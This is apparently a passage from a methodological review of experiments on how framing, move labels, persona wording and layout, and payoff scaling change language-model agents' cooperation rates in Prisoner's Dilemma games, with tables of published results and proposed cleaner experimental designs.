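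These shifts are far smaller than GPT-4's 99 points, but they don't show that newer models are more stable, because the experiments differed. Lorè and Heydari changed the relationship between the players and collected single decisions. Ye and colleagues changed a few phrases in a ten-round game, where an agent can soon respond to the other player's moves as well as the wording.

Even the choice between two conventional descriptions may matter. GPT-5.2 cooperated in at most 80.7% of rounds under the canonical wording, since the moralized wording added 19.3 points and no rate can exceed 100%. In another arm of the study, with the same plain persona and payoffs, it cooperated in 98.2%. The prompt in that arm also named the Prisoner's Dilemma but differed in details, such as lacking the canonical version's reminder that the goal is to maximise total points. Ye and colleagues did not set out to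 compare these two prompts, so the gap of at least 17.5 points is only suggestive. But if they had used the other prompt as their baseline, moral vocabulary could have raised cooperation by less than 2 points.

### Are the three descriptions equivalent?

The three versions are formally the same game, because each pair of moves leads to the same payoffs in all of them. But the risk version describes cooperation as "safer", which is false for a single round, because a cooperator can get 0 points while a defector always gets at least 1.

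The prompt describes cooperation as the "safer" choice in each round, next to payoffs that contradict the ordinary meaning of the word. The label is easier to defend over several rounds, since defection can provoke retaliation and an early defection against Tit-for-Tat is the riskier choice. A defector's payoffs are also more spread out, at 1 or 5 rather than 0 or 3. An agent that cooperates more under this wording may have believed the adjective, and one that cooperates less may have noticed that it was wrong, but the cooperation rate alone doesn't show which of these happened.

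The moralized version has a different problem, since it changes several things at once. It renames defection as exploitation, drops the name of the game, and calls the opponent "the other person", although in self-play the opponent is another copy of the model. An agent could reasonably treat a person differently from a program. Any of these three changes, alone or together, might explain GPT-5.2's extra 19 points.

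The request for an answer stays the same throughout, so an agent that has just read about exploiting someone must translate that move into the word "Defect" to choose it. A researcher would have to vary the changes separately to find out which one matters, for example by using moral and neutral names for the moves both with and without the name of the game.

### When a model recognises the game

Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, comes closer to this kind of separation by swapping the meanings of "cooperate" and "defect". In the standard version, two prisoners who cooperate serve one year each and two who defect serve three. A lone defector goes free while the other prisoner serves five years. In the swapped version, two who defect serve one year each, and a lone cooperator goes free. Only the labels change, so a player who reads the payoffs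 should swap its answers too.

Ong tested three wordings of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. The first names the game, the second omits the name but keeps the prisoners and the two verbs, and the third is a neutral version that describes a competition in which players choose X or Y and lose dollars. GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo each played 20 runs per condition, both with and without a request to reason first. Ong counted only the opening move of each run.

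The table converts the results into the share of runs in which the model chose the mutually beneficial move, whatever its label. The figure before the arrow is for the standard labels, and the figure after it is for the swapped labels.

| Model | Game named | Name omitted | X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 100% → 0% | 100% → 35% | 95% → 100% |
| GPT-4o, answer only | 100% → 0% | 100% → 70% | 75% → 70% |
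| Mistral-Nemo, reasoning first | 100% → 0% | 90% → 15% | 89% → 75% |
| Mistral-Nemo, answer only | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 90% |

When the prompt named the game, both models wrote "cooperate" every time, even when the labels were swapped so that "cooperate" was the selfish move, which lets one prisoner go free at the other's expense. A harness that counts the word "cooperate" would have reported perfect cooperation in both versions, but cooperation measured by the payoffs fell from 100% to 0% after the swap. The models' written reasoning suggests that they chose the word because they recognized the game. Both wrote that Tit-for-Tat does well in this game and begins by cooperating, and neither adjusted that advice to the new payoffs.

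Leaving out the game's name helped GPT-4o only partly, because it identified the game from the description. When asked to reason, it copied some of the swapped payoffs correctly but still assumed that a defector goes free. Ong suggests that reasoning may strengthen such assumptions, since GPT-4o adapted in 7 of 20 runs with reasoning and in 14 without it. The number of runs is small, however, and under the neutral wording GPT-4o adapted more often with reasoning than without it.

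When the moves were called X and Y, both models chose the mutually beneficial move about as often under either labelling. This is good evidence that they could use the payoff table when familiar words did not interfere. The neutral wording doesn't completely isolate the effect of those words, because it also replaces prison years with dollars and calls the game a competition. The rules also list the mutually beneficial outcome first in both labellings, so a model that favoured the first move it read about would also appear to follow the payoffs.

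Both models are old, and Ong did not test any of the newer ones trained to reason at length. Swapping the labels is still a useful check for any model, because it requires no theory of how a cooperative agent should play. An agent's attitude to the other player should not depend on how the experimenter labels the rows of the table.

Ong used similarly disguised wording in a later experiment with models that accept pictures as well as text. *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the effects of showing six models pictures of kindness or aggression next to the rules. The pictures contained no information about the payoffs, but five models defected more often with the aggressive ones. The defection rate rose from 63% to 73% in Pixtral-12B and from 30% to 38% in Qwen 2.5 VL, but did not change in Llama 3.2. Most of the difference disappeared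 when Qwen and Pixtral reasoned before answering. Reasoning therefore seems to help a model ignore an irrelevant picture, though it did not stop either model from being misled by a familiar name attached to unfamiliar payoffs.

### Scenarios without a payoff table

All the prompts so far state the payoffs as numbers, which makes it obvious that the situation is a game. Robinson and Burden wanted prompts closer to what a model might receive in use, so they had Llama 3.3 write stories with the structure of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, varying the topic, the relationship between the parties and whether the setting was real or imaginary. They gave it the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 but told it to leave the numbers out of the stories. To avoid repetition, they had it write the stories in batches of ten, with summaries of the earlier ones in its prompt.

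GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 then chose between decision A and decision B in 100 stories for each combination. Robinson and Burden presented every story twice, with the letters swapped, to control for any preference for the first option. They also told the models to ignore any future dealings between the parties.

As one would expect, the models cooperated most with allies and least with enemies. GPT-4o cooperated in 72% of cases with allies, 61% with neutral parties and 44% with enemies, while Llama 3.3 cooperated in 54%, 49% and 40%. Topic mattered even more than the relationship for some models. Llama 3.3's cooperation rate, for example, ranged from 26% in sporting events to 75% in twenty-first-century world politics.

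Averaging across scenarios could hide large effects. GPT-4o cooperated equally often in real and imaginary settings overall (59%), but Robinson and Burden report that its cooperation rate for allies in fifth-century politics fell from 98% to 37% when the setting became imaginary.

Much of this variation was systematic, so knowing what kind of story an agent will face helps predict its behaviour. A statistical model given only the topic, relationship, setting and order of the options correctly predicted 70% to 74% of the choices. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right roughly 52% to 59% of the time.

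These stories may not all present the same game. In one, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible loan conditions. If both choose strict conditions, they achieve moderate success. If only the World Bank chooses flexible conditions, it gains a short-term boost to its reputation. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if the World Bank prefers that boost to the moderate success, and a sensible reader might prefer the success. A model that cooperates here may simply have judged the shared success to be worth more, in which case it faced no dilemma.

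In Robinson and Burden's study, which partly answers this question, the models often recognised the structure in their written reasoning, but their choices varied just as much in stories they explicitly identified as a Prisoner's Dilemma. This also qualifies Ong's result. Recognising the game led to one fixed opening when the prompt named the repeated version and asked for "cooperate" or "defect", but it didn't determine the model's choice in a one-shot story about allies or enemies.

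### Is it a mistake to respond to the story?

A critic of these tests could say that a sensible player should respond to context. People do, and they have little reason to treat a friend exactly like a business rival. The payoff table records points, and a player may care about more than its own points.

The story told in the rules could change play by changing how much a player values the other player's points. Suppose a player values each of those points at w times its own. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperation is at least as good once w reaches 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so the threshold is only 1/4. A player who values a friend's points at two thirds of its own or more has no reason to defect, whatever the friend does. If a story about friends raises w enough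 and a story about executives leaves it near zero, a player can make opposite choices in the two stories without being inconsistent.

A story can also change what a player expects the other to do. Expecting the other to cooperate is reason enough to cooperate in a Stag Hunt, and it can be in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, defection gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does, so expectations can't justify a switch to cooperation. GPT-4's rise from 0% to 99% cooperation in that game requires some concern for the other player, an implied instruction to compromise, or a choice made without weighing payoffs.

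Ye and colleagues take a similar view in their audit procedure. They classify the framing of a game as "context-relevant", meaning that it has a recognised counterpart in research on people. They therefore treat sensitivity to framing as a limit on when a claim about cooperation holds, not as evidence that the claim is an artefact of the software. This seems right when the framing is a story about friends. It is too lenient for the risk wording, where the cue conflicts with the payoffs, and it does not apply to the models that wrote "cooperate" under Ong's swapped labels.

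Even when agents respond reasonably to context, their responses limit what a test with a single wording can show. If the agents are simulating people, a change in wording may shift their choices in the same direction as people's but several times as far. A purchasing agent may also negotiate price differently when one user writes "our friends at the supplier" and another writes "the vendor", though neither user meant the wording as an instruction about price.

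Averaging over several stories is not enough by itself. GPT-4's average across the business and friendly versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma is about 49%, which doesn't match its behaviour in either version.

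## Personas: what they say and how they are laid out

A story about two friends may lead a model to care more about the other player's points. A persona can influence this explicitly, by telling the model that it is generous or ruthless. Changing what the persona says is a treatment and should affect how the agent plays. Presenting the same persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table should make no difference. But people who turn a paragraph into bullets usually rewrite it as well, so it is easy to change both content and layout at once.

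### Philanthropists and equities traders

Phelps and Russell (2023), in *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behaviour in Large Language Models Using Experimental Economics*, tested whether GPT-3.5 could play in line with a short character description. They used GPT-4 to write three characters of each of four types: altruistic (such as a selfless philanthropist), competitive (a ruthless equities trader), selfish (a shrewd businessperson) and mixed (a pragmatic manager). Of the three controls, one described the model as a participant in a psychology experiment, one described it as a helpful assistant, and one left the persona blank.

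Each character played a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma 30 times against each of four scripted partners. One partner always cooperated, one always defected, and two played Tit-for-Tat, one opening with cooperation and the other with defection. The moves were neutrally named "project green" and "project blue", and the payoffs were $7, $5, $3 and $0. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 cooperated.

| Persona | All four partners | Always-Cooperate | Always-Defect |
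|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90% | 88% | 92% |
| Mixed | 52% | 39% | 65% |
| Selfish | 15% | 0% | 29% |
| Competitive | 14% | 0% | 29% |
| Participant in an experiment | 64% | 93% | 32% |
| Helpful assistant | 51% | 44% | 59% |
| Blank | 46% | 43% | 51% |

The averages differ in the expected direction, but the responses to particular partners make little sense. Selfish characters cooperated in 29% of rounds with a partner who always defected, earning nothing in each of those rounds instead of $3. They almost never cooperated with the Tit-for-Tat partner that opened with cooperation, although cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns $32 against that partner and constant defection earns only $22. GPT-3.5's choices seem to reflect the general tone of each description rather than what a selfish person would do against each partner.

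The model cooperated mainly with partners who cooperated, as people tend to, only when its persona was "participant in a psychology experiment". It didn't do this when the persona was left blank, so leaving out the persona and giving the model a bland one are different conditions.

Cooperation also varied among the mixed characters. Against the constant defector, an "ethical investor" cooperated in 94% of rounds, while the other two mixed characters cooperated in about half. A researcher who tested only one of them could have got either result.

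In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, a revision dated July 2024, Phelps and Russell added the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. They found that GPT-3.5 followed the personas best in this one-shot game. They also reported some evidence of reciprocity among cooperative characters in the repeated game, a more favourable conclusion than the first version's. They describe an earlier experiment by Horton in which older versions of GPT-3 did not respond to persona prompts at all.

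### Five traits, one of which matters

Newer models follow personas more strategically. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) used the Big Five, a standard framework that measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They first gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 a 44-item personality questionnaire 20 times each. The models' average agreeableness scores were between 4.24 and 4.27 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.66 for people.

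The models then played ten-round games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in 100 trials per condition. Their opponents were Always-Cooperate, Always-Defect, Random, Tit-for-Tat and Grim trigger. The baseline prompt contained no persona. The prompt in a second condition contained the model's own questionnaire scores, with a sentence explaining each. Each of ten further conditions set one trait to 1 or 5 and left the other four at their measured values.

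Giving the models their own scores either raised cooperation or left it about the same. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o cooperated more with Always-Defect and Random, and earned fewer points as a result. Without a persona, GPT-5 often cooperated until the last round and then defected. With its own scores in the prompt, it cooperated in almost every round with the three opponents that reward or at least never punish cooperation, while its cooperation with Always-Defect hardly changed. This reduced its earnings only slightly, by two points a game against Tit-for-Tat.

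The extreme scores had a much larger effect, but mainly for agreeableness. With agreeableness set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 cooperated in 0% of rounds against every opponent. With it set to 5, both cooperated more, although GPT-5 still cooperated less against Always-Defect and Random. The other four traits made little difference in either model. In GPT-3.5-turbo, extraversion also had an effect, though a weaker one.

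GPT-5 ran with its reasoning effort set to "minimal", so these results may not show how it would play with more time to reason.

### A trait or an instruction to cooperate?

Sakai and colleagues conclude that agreeableness is the dominant trait behind cooperation, but their prompt comes close to instructing agreeable agents to cooperate. It describes an agreeableness score of 5 as "You are highly cooperative and trusting" and a score of 1 as "strongly prioritizing self-interest". Only the agreeableness descriptions mention cooperation or self-interest. The prompt also instructs the model to make choices that are "authentic to your personality profile", and the moves are called "Cooperate" and "Defect".

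Even the condition that uses the models' own scores contains this cue. All three models scored in the range that the prompt describes as "generally cooperative and trusting", so each model's prompt described it as cooperative before it played. The comparison with the baseline therefore doesn't show what happens when a model is merely informed of its personality.

Setting GPT-5's agreeableness to 1 had a large effect, but setting its openness to 1 did not, even though openness moved further from its measured value (3.69 points, compared with 3.27 for agreeableness). The size of the change in score therefore doesn't explain the results. Something in the content of the agreeableness description must be responsible, but it could be either the trait or the word "cooperative".

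GPT-5 limited its cooperation with Always-Defect, which is some evidence that it did more than obey an instruction to cooperate. An agent that followed such an instruction literally would cooperate with everyone. However, the rules also told the model to earn as many points as possible, so it could have been balancing two instructions without representing a character at all.

The low-agreeableness result is harder to explain as self-interest. Constant defection does badly against Tit-for-Tat, so an agent that put its own interests first should have tried cooperating. But the description also called the agent "highly competitive" and "confrontational", and a player who wants above all to avoid being outscored has a reason to defect every time. The persona therefore combines two motives that lead to different play against a reciprocating opponent.

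In the older experiment, GPT-3.5 cooperated far more as a philanthropist than as a trader, even though the moves were called green and blue. This is some evidence that the model connected the persona with the payoffs, at least crudely, rather than just matching words in the persona to the names of the moves.

Even when the moves have neutral labels, models don't always cooperate more under a cooperative persona than under a selfish one. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish", and called the moves Option A and Option B. When no payoff in the prompt exceeded 1, all five cooperated more under the selfish persona. At larger payoffs, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more under the cooperative persona.

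One possible explanation is that the models misread the payoffs, which this prompt states as penalties to minimise. Option B counts as cooperation because it always gives the player a larger penalty than Option A. A model that mistook the penalties for rewards would think Option B always gave it a larger reward, and would choose B when told to be selfish. It would also think both players did better if they both chose Option A, and would choose A when told to be cooperative. The Chinese and Arabic prompts could easily lead to this mistake, because they list penalties but include an instruction to maximise a reward. This explanation is untested, and it would fit the Claude and Gemini results only if the mistake were more common with small numbers.

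A cleaner test of the trait explanation would describe an agreeable person without using words that fit the game. The questionnaire already has suitable items, such as forgiving others easily and not being rude. If cooperation still rose when the moves were called X and Y, the model would be inferring how such a person would play. The experiment should also include an agent given only a plain instruction to cooperate, with no personality description. If that agent treated each opponent exactly as the agreeable one did, there would be little reason to attribute the behavior to a trait.

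### One persona as prose, bullets and a table

Ye and colleagues presented the strategic persona from their harness as plain prose, a bulleted list and a two-column table, keeping the payoffs and the rest of the prompt the same. In self-play, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the prose version and 23.0% with the bulleted list, a drop of 75.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 62.0 to 88.3). The average payoff fell by 1.48 points a round.

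The gap between altruistic and selfish characters in GPT-3.5 was also about 75 points. The models and games differ too much for a precise comparison, but a change meant to preserve the persona's meaning had about as large an effect as one would expect from reversing that meaning.

The table gives the changes in self-play for all four models, in percentage points. Asterisks again mark statistically significant changes.

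| Change of layout | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose to bullets | −75.2* | −77.7* | −35.7* | −1.3* |
| Prose to table | −1.2 | −14.3* | −36.0* | −7.7* |
| Bullets to table | +74.0* | +63.3* | −0.3 | −6.3 |

The interval for GPT-5.2 is wide for 30 pairs of runs and implies that the drop in cooperation had a standard deviation of about 35 points across pairs. Cooperation was nearly constant under the prose version, so most of this variation must come from the bulleted version. Its 23.0% average probably combines many runs of near-total defection with a few in which the agents mostly cooperated.

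The prose and bulleted versions differ in wording as well as format, which gives some reason to question Ye and colleagues' description of the three versions as the same persona in different formats. The prose opens with a description, "You are a strategic participant focused on maximizing your long-term payoff", and then gives two instructions about studying and adapting to the opponent. The bullets are all commands, starting with "Maximize your long-term payoff". The list also makes competitiveness more prominent by moving it from a closing phrase, "while staying competitive", to a line of its own, "Stay strategic and competitive". A model that defects more after reading the list may be responding to this emphasis and not to the bullets themselves.

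The comparison between bullets and table is closer to a pure test of layout, because the table contains the same four commands word for word and adds only column headings and the row labels "Goal", "Observation focus", "Strategy" and "Style". GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated far more with the table than with the bullets, so the commands alone can't explain why they defected so often with the bullets. The labels may matter, since listing competitiveness under "Style" could make it seem less important than the long-term payoff, which is listed under "Goal".

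Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved differently. Its cooperation fell by about 36 points with either the bullets or the table, as would be expected if the change from description to commands affected it and the layout didn't. The experiment may therefore have measured sensitivity to wording in Gemini and sensitivity to layout or labels in other models.

The researchers' May 2026 paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, gives slightly different figures for the change from prose to bullets: 76 points for GPT-5.2 and about 77, 36 and 1 for the other models. The figures above are from the October 2026 version. The May paper reports essentially no effect on DeepSeek, but the October results show a drop of 7.7 points when the persona changes from prose to a table, so a model that is stable between two layouts may still respond to another.

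In self-play, GPT-5.2's results were similar whether the persona was laid out as prose or as a table, but against fixed opponents, its cooperation rates under the two layouts differed by an average of 58.9 points.

Layout also affected a task outside game theory. Ye and colleagues gave agents in a simulated social network their profiles as either bullets or prose, then compared matched decisions. GPT-5.2 chose the same type of action, such as replying or reposting, in 99.7% of cases, but the same target in only 55.1%. For a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, the figures were 66.3% and 14.4%. Some of this disagreement could be random, and comparing two sets of runs with the same layout would show how much. The group-level results are clearer because they average over many decisions. GPT-5.2's agents interacted significantly less with others who shared their opinions when given prose profiles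 rather than bullets.

### Separating the layout from the wording

A stricter test would vary wording and layout independently. For this persona, it needs at least four versions:

| | Prose | Bullets |
|---|---|---|
| **Description** | "You aim to maximize your long-term payoff. You study your opponent…" | The same sentences, one per line |
| **Commands** | "Maximize your long-term payoff. Study your opponent…" | The same sentences, one per line |

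Let C(w, l) be the cooperation rate with wording w and layout l. The average effect of changing from prose to bullets is

½ [C(description, bullets) − C(description, prose) + C(commands, bullets) − C(commands, prose)].

The two differences should be reported separately as well, since they could have opposite signs and cancel out. The published comparison of prose and bullets is roughly between the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table, so it changes both factors at once.

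Both layouts should contain the same words in the same order. To include a table, the researcher would add its row labels to the other versions too, for example by starting a bullet with "Goal:". Otherwise the comparison would again mix the effect of the layout with that of the labels. It would also help to repeat the test with a cooperative persona, because all the evidence from this game concerns a competitive one.

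Studies of other tasks show that comparing persona layouts requires care, because rewriting a persona can also change its content. *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025), which simulates an economics experiment with the survey answers of real people, presents 65 answers either as a list of questions and answers or as a life story written by GPT-4o. A story can connect facts, stress some of them and suggest motives, so any difference in behaviour might come from what GPT-4o added. *PersonaFactory* (2026), which uses personas to vary the style of users' prompts, controls for this more tightly by rewriting each structured profile as free text with the same facts and a matched length. In comparisons on 800 items, judges preferred the style of the structured version 50.2% to 51.3% of the time. This shows that layout can stop mattering once content and length are equal, though judgements of writing style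 are a poor guide to choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Choosing a persona for a harness

A researcher who wants to know how a model plays by default should leave the persona out. The result still describes the model under one prompt, because the rules and the answer request also affect how it plays. Adding a supposedly neutral persona such as "You are a helpful assistant" creates a separate condition, so a study that uses this line should also run the game without it.

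The right persona for testing an agent that a company plans to deploy is the one in the agent's real instructions. Its layout is worth testing even if the wording is final, because a developer may later move the text into a template with headings and bullets. In simulations of people, the persona's content is part of the hypothesis. Researchers need several texts for each type of person to show that a result doesn't depend on one character, as it did with the ethical investor.

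A study that compares personas should give them all the same layout. If the selfish persona is a list and the cooperative one is a paragraph, the layout alone could produce a 75-point difference in a model like GPT-5.2. Running every persona in every layout is better still, because it shows whether the effect of the content persists across layouts. A persona that tells the agent to maximise its payoff adds a goal to whatever the rules already state, so the researcher should keep that instruction identical across personas or vary it deliberately.

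Researchers have to repeat these checks for each model. A pilot with DeepSeek V3.2 would have shown only a 1.3-point difference in cooperation between prose and bulleted personas, and a researcher might reasonably have stopped there. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the same change lowered cooperation by 77.7 points.

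## Whether agents respond to incentives or to the goal the prompt states

Many harnesses give the agent a goal, either in its persona or in the rules, usually to earn as many points as possible. Defection is then hard to interpret. The agent may be following the stated goal, responding to the payoffs, or acting on a tendency it would have under any prompt.

In chat assistants, sycophancy usually means agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy, such as when a model gives the right answer to a sum and abandons it as soon as the user objects. Something similar could happen in a game, even though nobody offers an opinion to agree with. The agent might choose the move that the payoffs, or an instruction such as "maximize your points", seem to favor because that looks like the expected answer. "Sycophancy to payoffs" is a working label for this, not an established term. Experiments on people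 have a related problem, called demand effects, in which participants guess what the experimenter hopes to see and behave accordingly.

### Four reasons to defect

An agent told to "maximize your points" may defect for several reasons. It may be following the stated goal, in which case it would pursue a different goal if the prompt gave one. It may have worked out that defecting earns more, in which case it would cooperate if cooperating earned more. It may have recognised the game and recalled that the textbook answer is to defect. Or it may have a selfish disposition and favour its own gain even when the prompt doesn't ask it to.

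These explanations can overlap. Obedience and disposition concern where the agent's aim comes from, while strategic reasoning and recall concern how it picks a move. An obedient agent, for example, could reason about the payoffs or recall a textbook answer. The table therefore shows what each explanation predicts when it is the main cause of the agent's behavior.

| Why the agent defects | Goal sentence removed | Reward R raised, uncertain end | All payoffs multiplied by 10 | Payoffs ranked in words, without numbers |
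|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience to the stated goal | Defects less | Cooperates more only if it works out that the goal now requires it | No change | Little change while the goal sentence stays |
| Strategic response to incentives | Still defects, if it assumes that points are what count | Cooperates more, if the rise makes cooperation pay | No change | No change in a single round; may change in a repeated game, where the sizes matter |
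| Recall of the textbook answer | No change while the game is recognisable | No change | No change | Defects less if the game becomes harder to recognise |
| Selfish disposition | Still defects | Cooperates more only if it sees that cooperation now pays | No change | Still defects |

Removing the goal sentence is a fairly weak test, because the agent must then guess what the points are for, and most readers of a payoff table would guess that more is better. Replacing the sentence with a different goal, such as maximising the two players' total, is more informative. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation produces 6 points in total, one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2. An agent that follows the stated goal should therefore switch to cooperation, while one that pursues its own points should keep defecting at least some of the time.

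### Which payoff changes should matter

A game with an uncertain end is the best test of the strategic explanation. If the agent knows which round is last, backward induction leads to defection under any Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, so a purely strategic agent playing against another would have no reason to respond to a larger reward.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Grim trigger's threshold, (T − R) / (T − P), is 0.5. Multiplying every payoff by 10 gives (50 − 30) / (50 − 10), which is still 0.5. Raising R from 3 to 4 lowers the threshold to (5 − 4) / (5 − 1) = 0.25. The next table shows a player's expected earnings against Grim trigger when the probability of continuing is 0.4.

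| T, R, P, S | Threshold | Cooperate throughout | Defect throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 50, 30, 10, 0 | 0.5 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| 5, 4, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Cooperation is the better choice only in the third version, so a strategic agent that expects the other player to reciprocate should cooperate there and defect in the first two. This holds only if the probability of continuing is between 0.25 and 0.5. At 0.8, the value in CoopEval, cooperation can be the better choice in all three versions.

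Recall alone can't explain why an agent cooperates more when R rises, but the agent isn't necessarily acting out of self-interest. To cooperate with a cooperator in a single round, a player must give the other's points a weight of at least w = (T − R) / (R − S). With T = 5 and S = 0, raising R from 3 to 4 lowers this minimum from 2/3 to 1/4, so generous players should also respond to the larger reward.

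It is harder to interpret a change in the agent's behavior when all the payoffs are multiplied by the same number. The change is a mistake if the agent cares only about points, since the game is the same in different units. But suppose the agent also regards cooperating as the decent thing to do, and this is worth 4 points to it however large the payoffs are. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 3 + 4 = 7 and defecting 5. After multiplication by 10, cooperating is worth 30 + 4 = 34 and defecting 50. This agent would cooperate in the small game and defect in the large one without being inconsistent. A fixed bonus like this should make single-round cooperation fall as the payoffs rise. If cooperation rises instead, or goes up and down, the result needs another explanation.

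### Ten scales and five languages

Han and colleagues scaled the penalties in a Prisoner's Dilemma with ten announced rounds. Their prompt describes a criminal interrogation with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, which the players are to minimise. They multiplied these penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Each of the five models played 200 games against copies of itself at each scale, for 10,000 games in all. The games were split equally among five languages and four pairings of cooperative or selfish personas.

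The table gives cooperation rates at four of the ten scales. The last column gives the gap between the highest and lowest rates across all ten, in percentage points.

| Model | × 0.01 | × 1 | × 10 | × 1,000 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 45.2% | 43.5% | 40.1% | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 57.6% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 68.2% | 19.0 |
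| Qwen3 235B | 47.6% | 41.6% | 42.2% | 41.1% | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 80.9% | 87.7% | 86.5% | 63.6 |

The highest of ten rates will always exceed the lowest, even if scale has no effect. Han and colleagues therefore shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times to see how large a gap chance would produce. The gaps for all five models were larger than chance could plausibly explain.

Multiplying the original penalties by 10 had a modest effect of at most about 7 points in any model. Much of the movement occurred with fractional penalties, where people would hardly notice a difference. In experiments with people, raising the real stakes usually has a modest effect, and mostly when the sums are large relative to income. The models are therefore unlikely to have simply learned this human response from text.

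Concern about stakes also explains the direction of the changes poorly. We would expect Qwen3's small decline from an agent with a fixed reason to cooperate, but GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20 cooperated more as the penalties grew. Grok's rate also fell from 87.7% at a factor of 10 to 65.4% at 100, then recovered to 86.5% at 1,000, which is hard to explain by any attitude to stakes.

Number formatting may be part of the explanation, since models break text into short pieces and fractions break up differently from whole numbers. In a small check on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, printing a third decimal place changed cooperation by about 1 point or less, while raising the factor from 0.1 to 1, with three decimals in both cases, changed it by 9.6 points. The extra zero therefore isn't the cause in that model, though other features of the numbers could be. The story and the persona could also matter, because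 they stay the same while the penalties grow.

The effect of scale varied by language. In every model, the gap between the highest and lowest rates was about twice as large in the most sensitive language as in the least sensitive one. English was the most sensitive for four of the five models, and Grok's rates in English differed by as much as 85.5 points.

The Arabic and Chinese prompts contain a faulty goal sentence that asks for the highest reward. It would be a useful test of whether agents follow the stated goal if the language had stayed the same, but a difference between Arabic and English could come from either the language or the goal sentence. To separate them, a researcher would have to put the faulty sentence into the English prompt and a correct one into the Arabic prompt. The faulty sentence can't be the main reason for the scale effect, though, because English has a consistent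 goal sentence and some of the largest effects.

Within each language, the goal and the strategic incentives were the same at every scale, so neither obedience to the stated goal nor strategic reasoning explains why the models' choices changed. Averaging over models would have hidden much of this change, because some models' cooperation rates rose while others fell. The combined rate varied by only 15.4 points across scales, compared with an average of 24.9 points within a model.

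### An instruction that GPT-4o did not follow

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) tests more clearly whether agents obey the prompt. It uses a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. The moves have neutral names, such as LEFT and WEST, and the prompt tells the agent to decide based on what it thinks "will maximize your points".

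The second mover can follow this instruction without guessing, because the first player has already moved and there will be no later round. Defecting earns more points whether the first player cooperated (T instead of R) or defected (P instead of S).

Lu and colleagues asked each model what it would do in each of the three positions, for six sets of payoffs, in 50 sessions. The table gives the average cooperation rates. The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger with 112 participants.

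| Player and prompt | Moving first | Replying to cooperation | Replying to defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, standard prompt | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, original human instructions | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, told to be purely self-interested | 66% | 100% | 34% |
| o3-mini, standard prompt | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| o4-mini, standard prompt | 2% | 1% | 0% |

GPT-4o responded to cooperation with cooperation 98% of the time, even though the prompt told it to maximise its points. Lu and colleagues then used a stronger prompt, which called for a "purely self-interested participant" whose goal was to earn as many points as possible. GPT-4o cooperated less often when moving first, but it returned cooperation every time and cooperated with defectors far more often than before, so in this game the stronger prompt did not simply make it defect.

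Cooperation by the first mover is easier to defend. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o guessed on average that 67% of other players would return cooperation and 33% would cooperate after a defection. Under its guesses for each set of payoffs, cooperating as the first mover has a higher expected payoff than defecting in three of the six sets. In two others the expected payoff is about a point lower, and in the last, with T = 90 and R = 45, it is about 7 points lower. So a self-interested agent with GPT-4o's optimistic beliefs could reasonably have cooperated in several of these games, but only as the first mover.

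The answer format may have contributed to the result. The prompt asks for a string of numbers and gives two samples, which begin "1 | 1 | 0" and "0 | 1 | 1", where 1 stands for the cooperative move. The first sample matches GPT-4o's usual answer under the standard prompt, and both describe strategies that return cooperation, so GPT-4o may have copied part of its strategy from them. Copying can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4o usually cooperated in all three positions under the original human instructions, and the two o-series models almost always answered the standard prompt with zeros.

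Lu and colleagues describe GPT-4o as largely insensitive to payoffs. Its first-move cooperation ranged only from 94% to 100% over the six sets, while the human rate ranged from 18% to 43%. Rates so close to 100% left little room for a larger reward to increase cooperation. GPT-4o's choices also changed little when Lu and colleagues raised the stated value of a point from $0.50 to $50 and then to $5,000.

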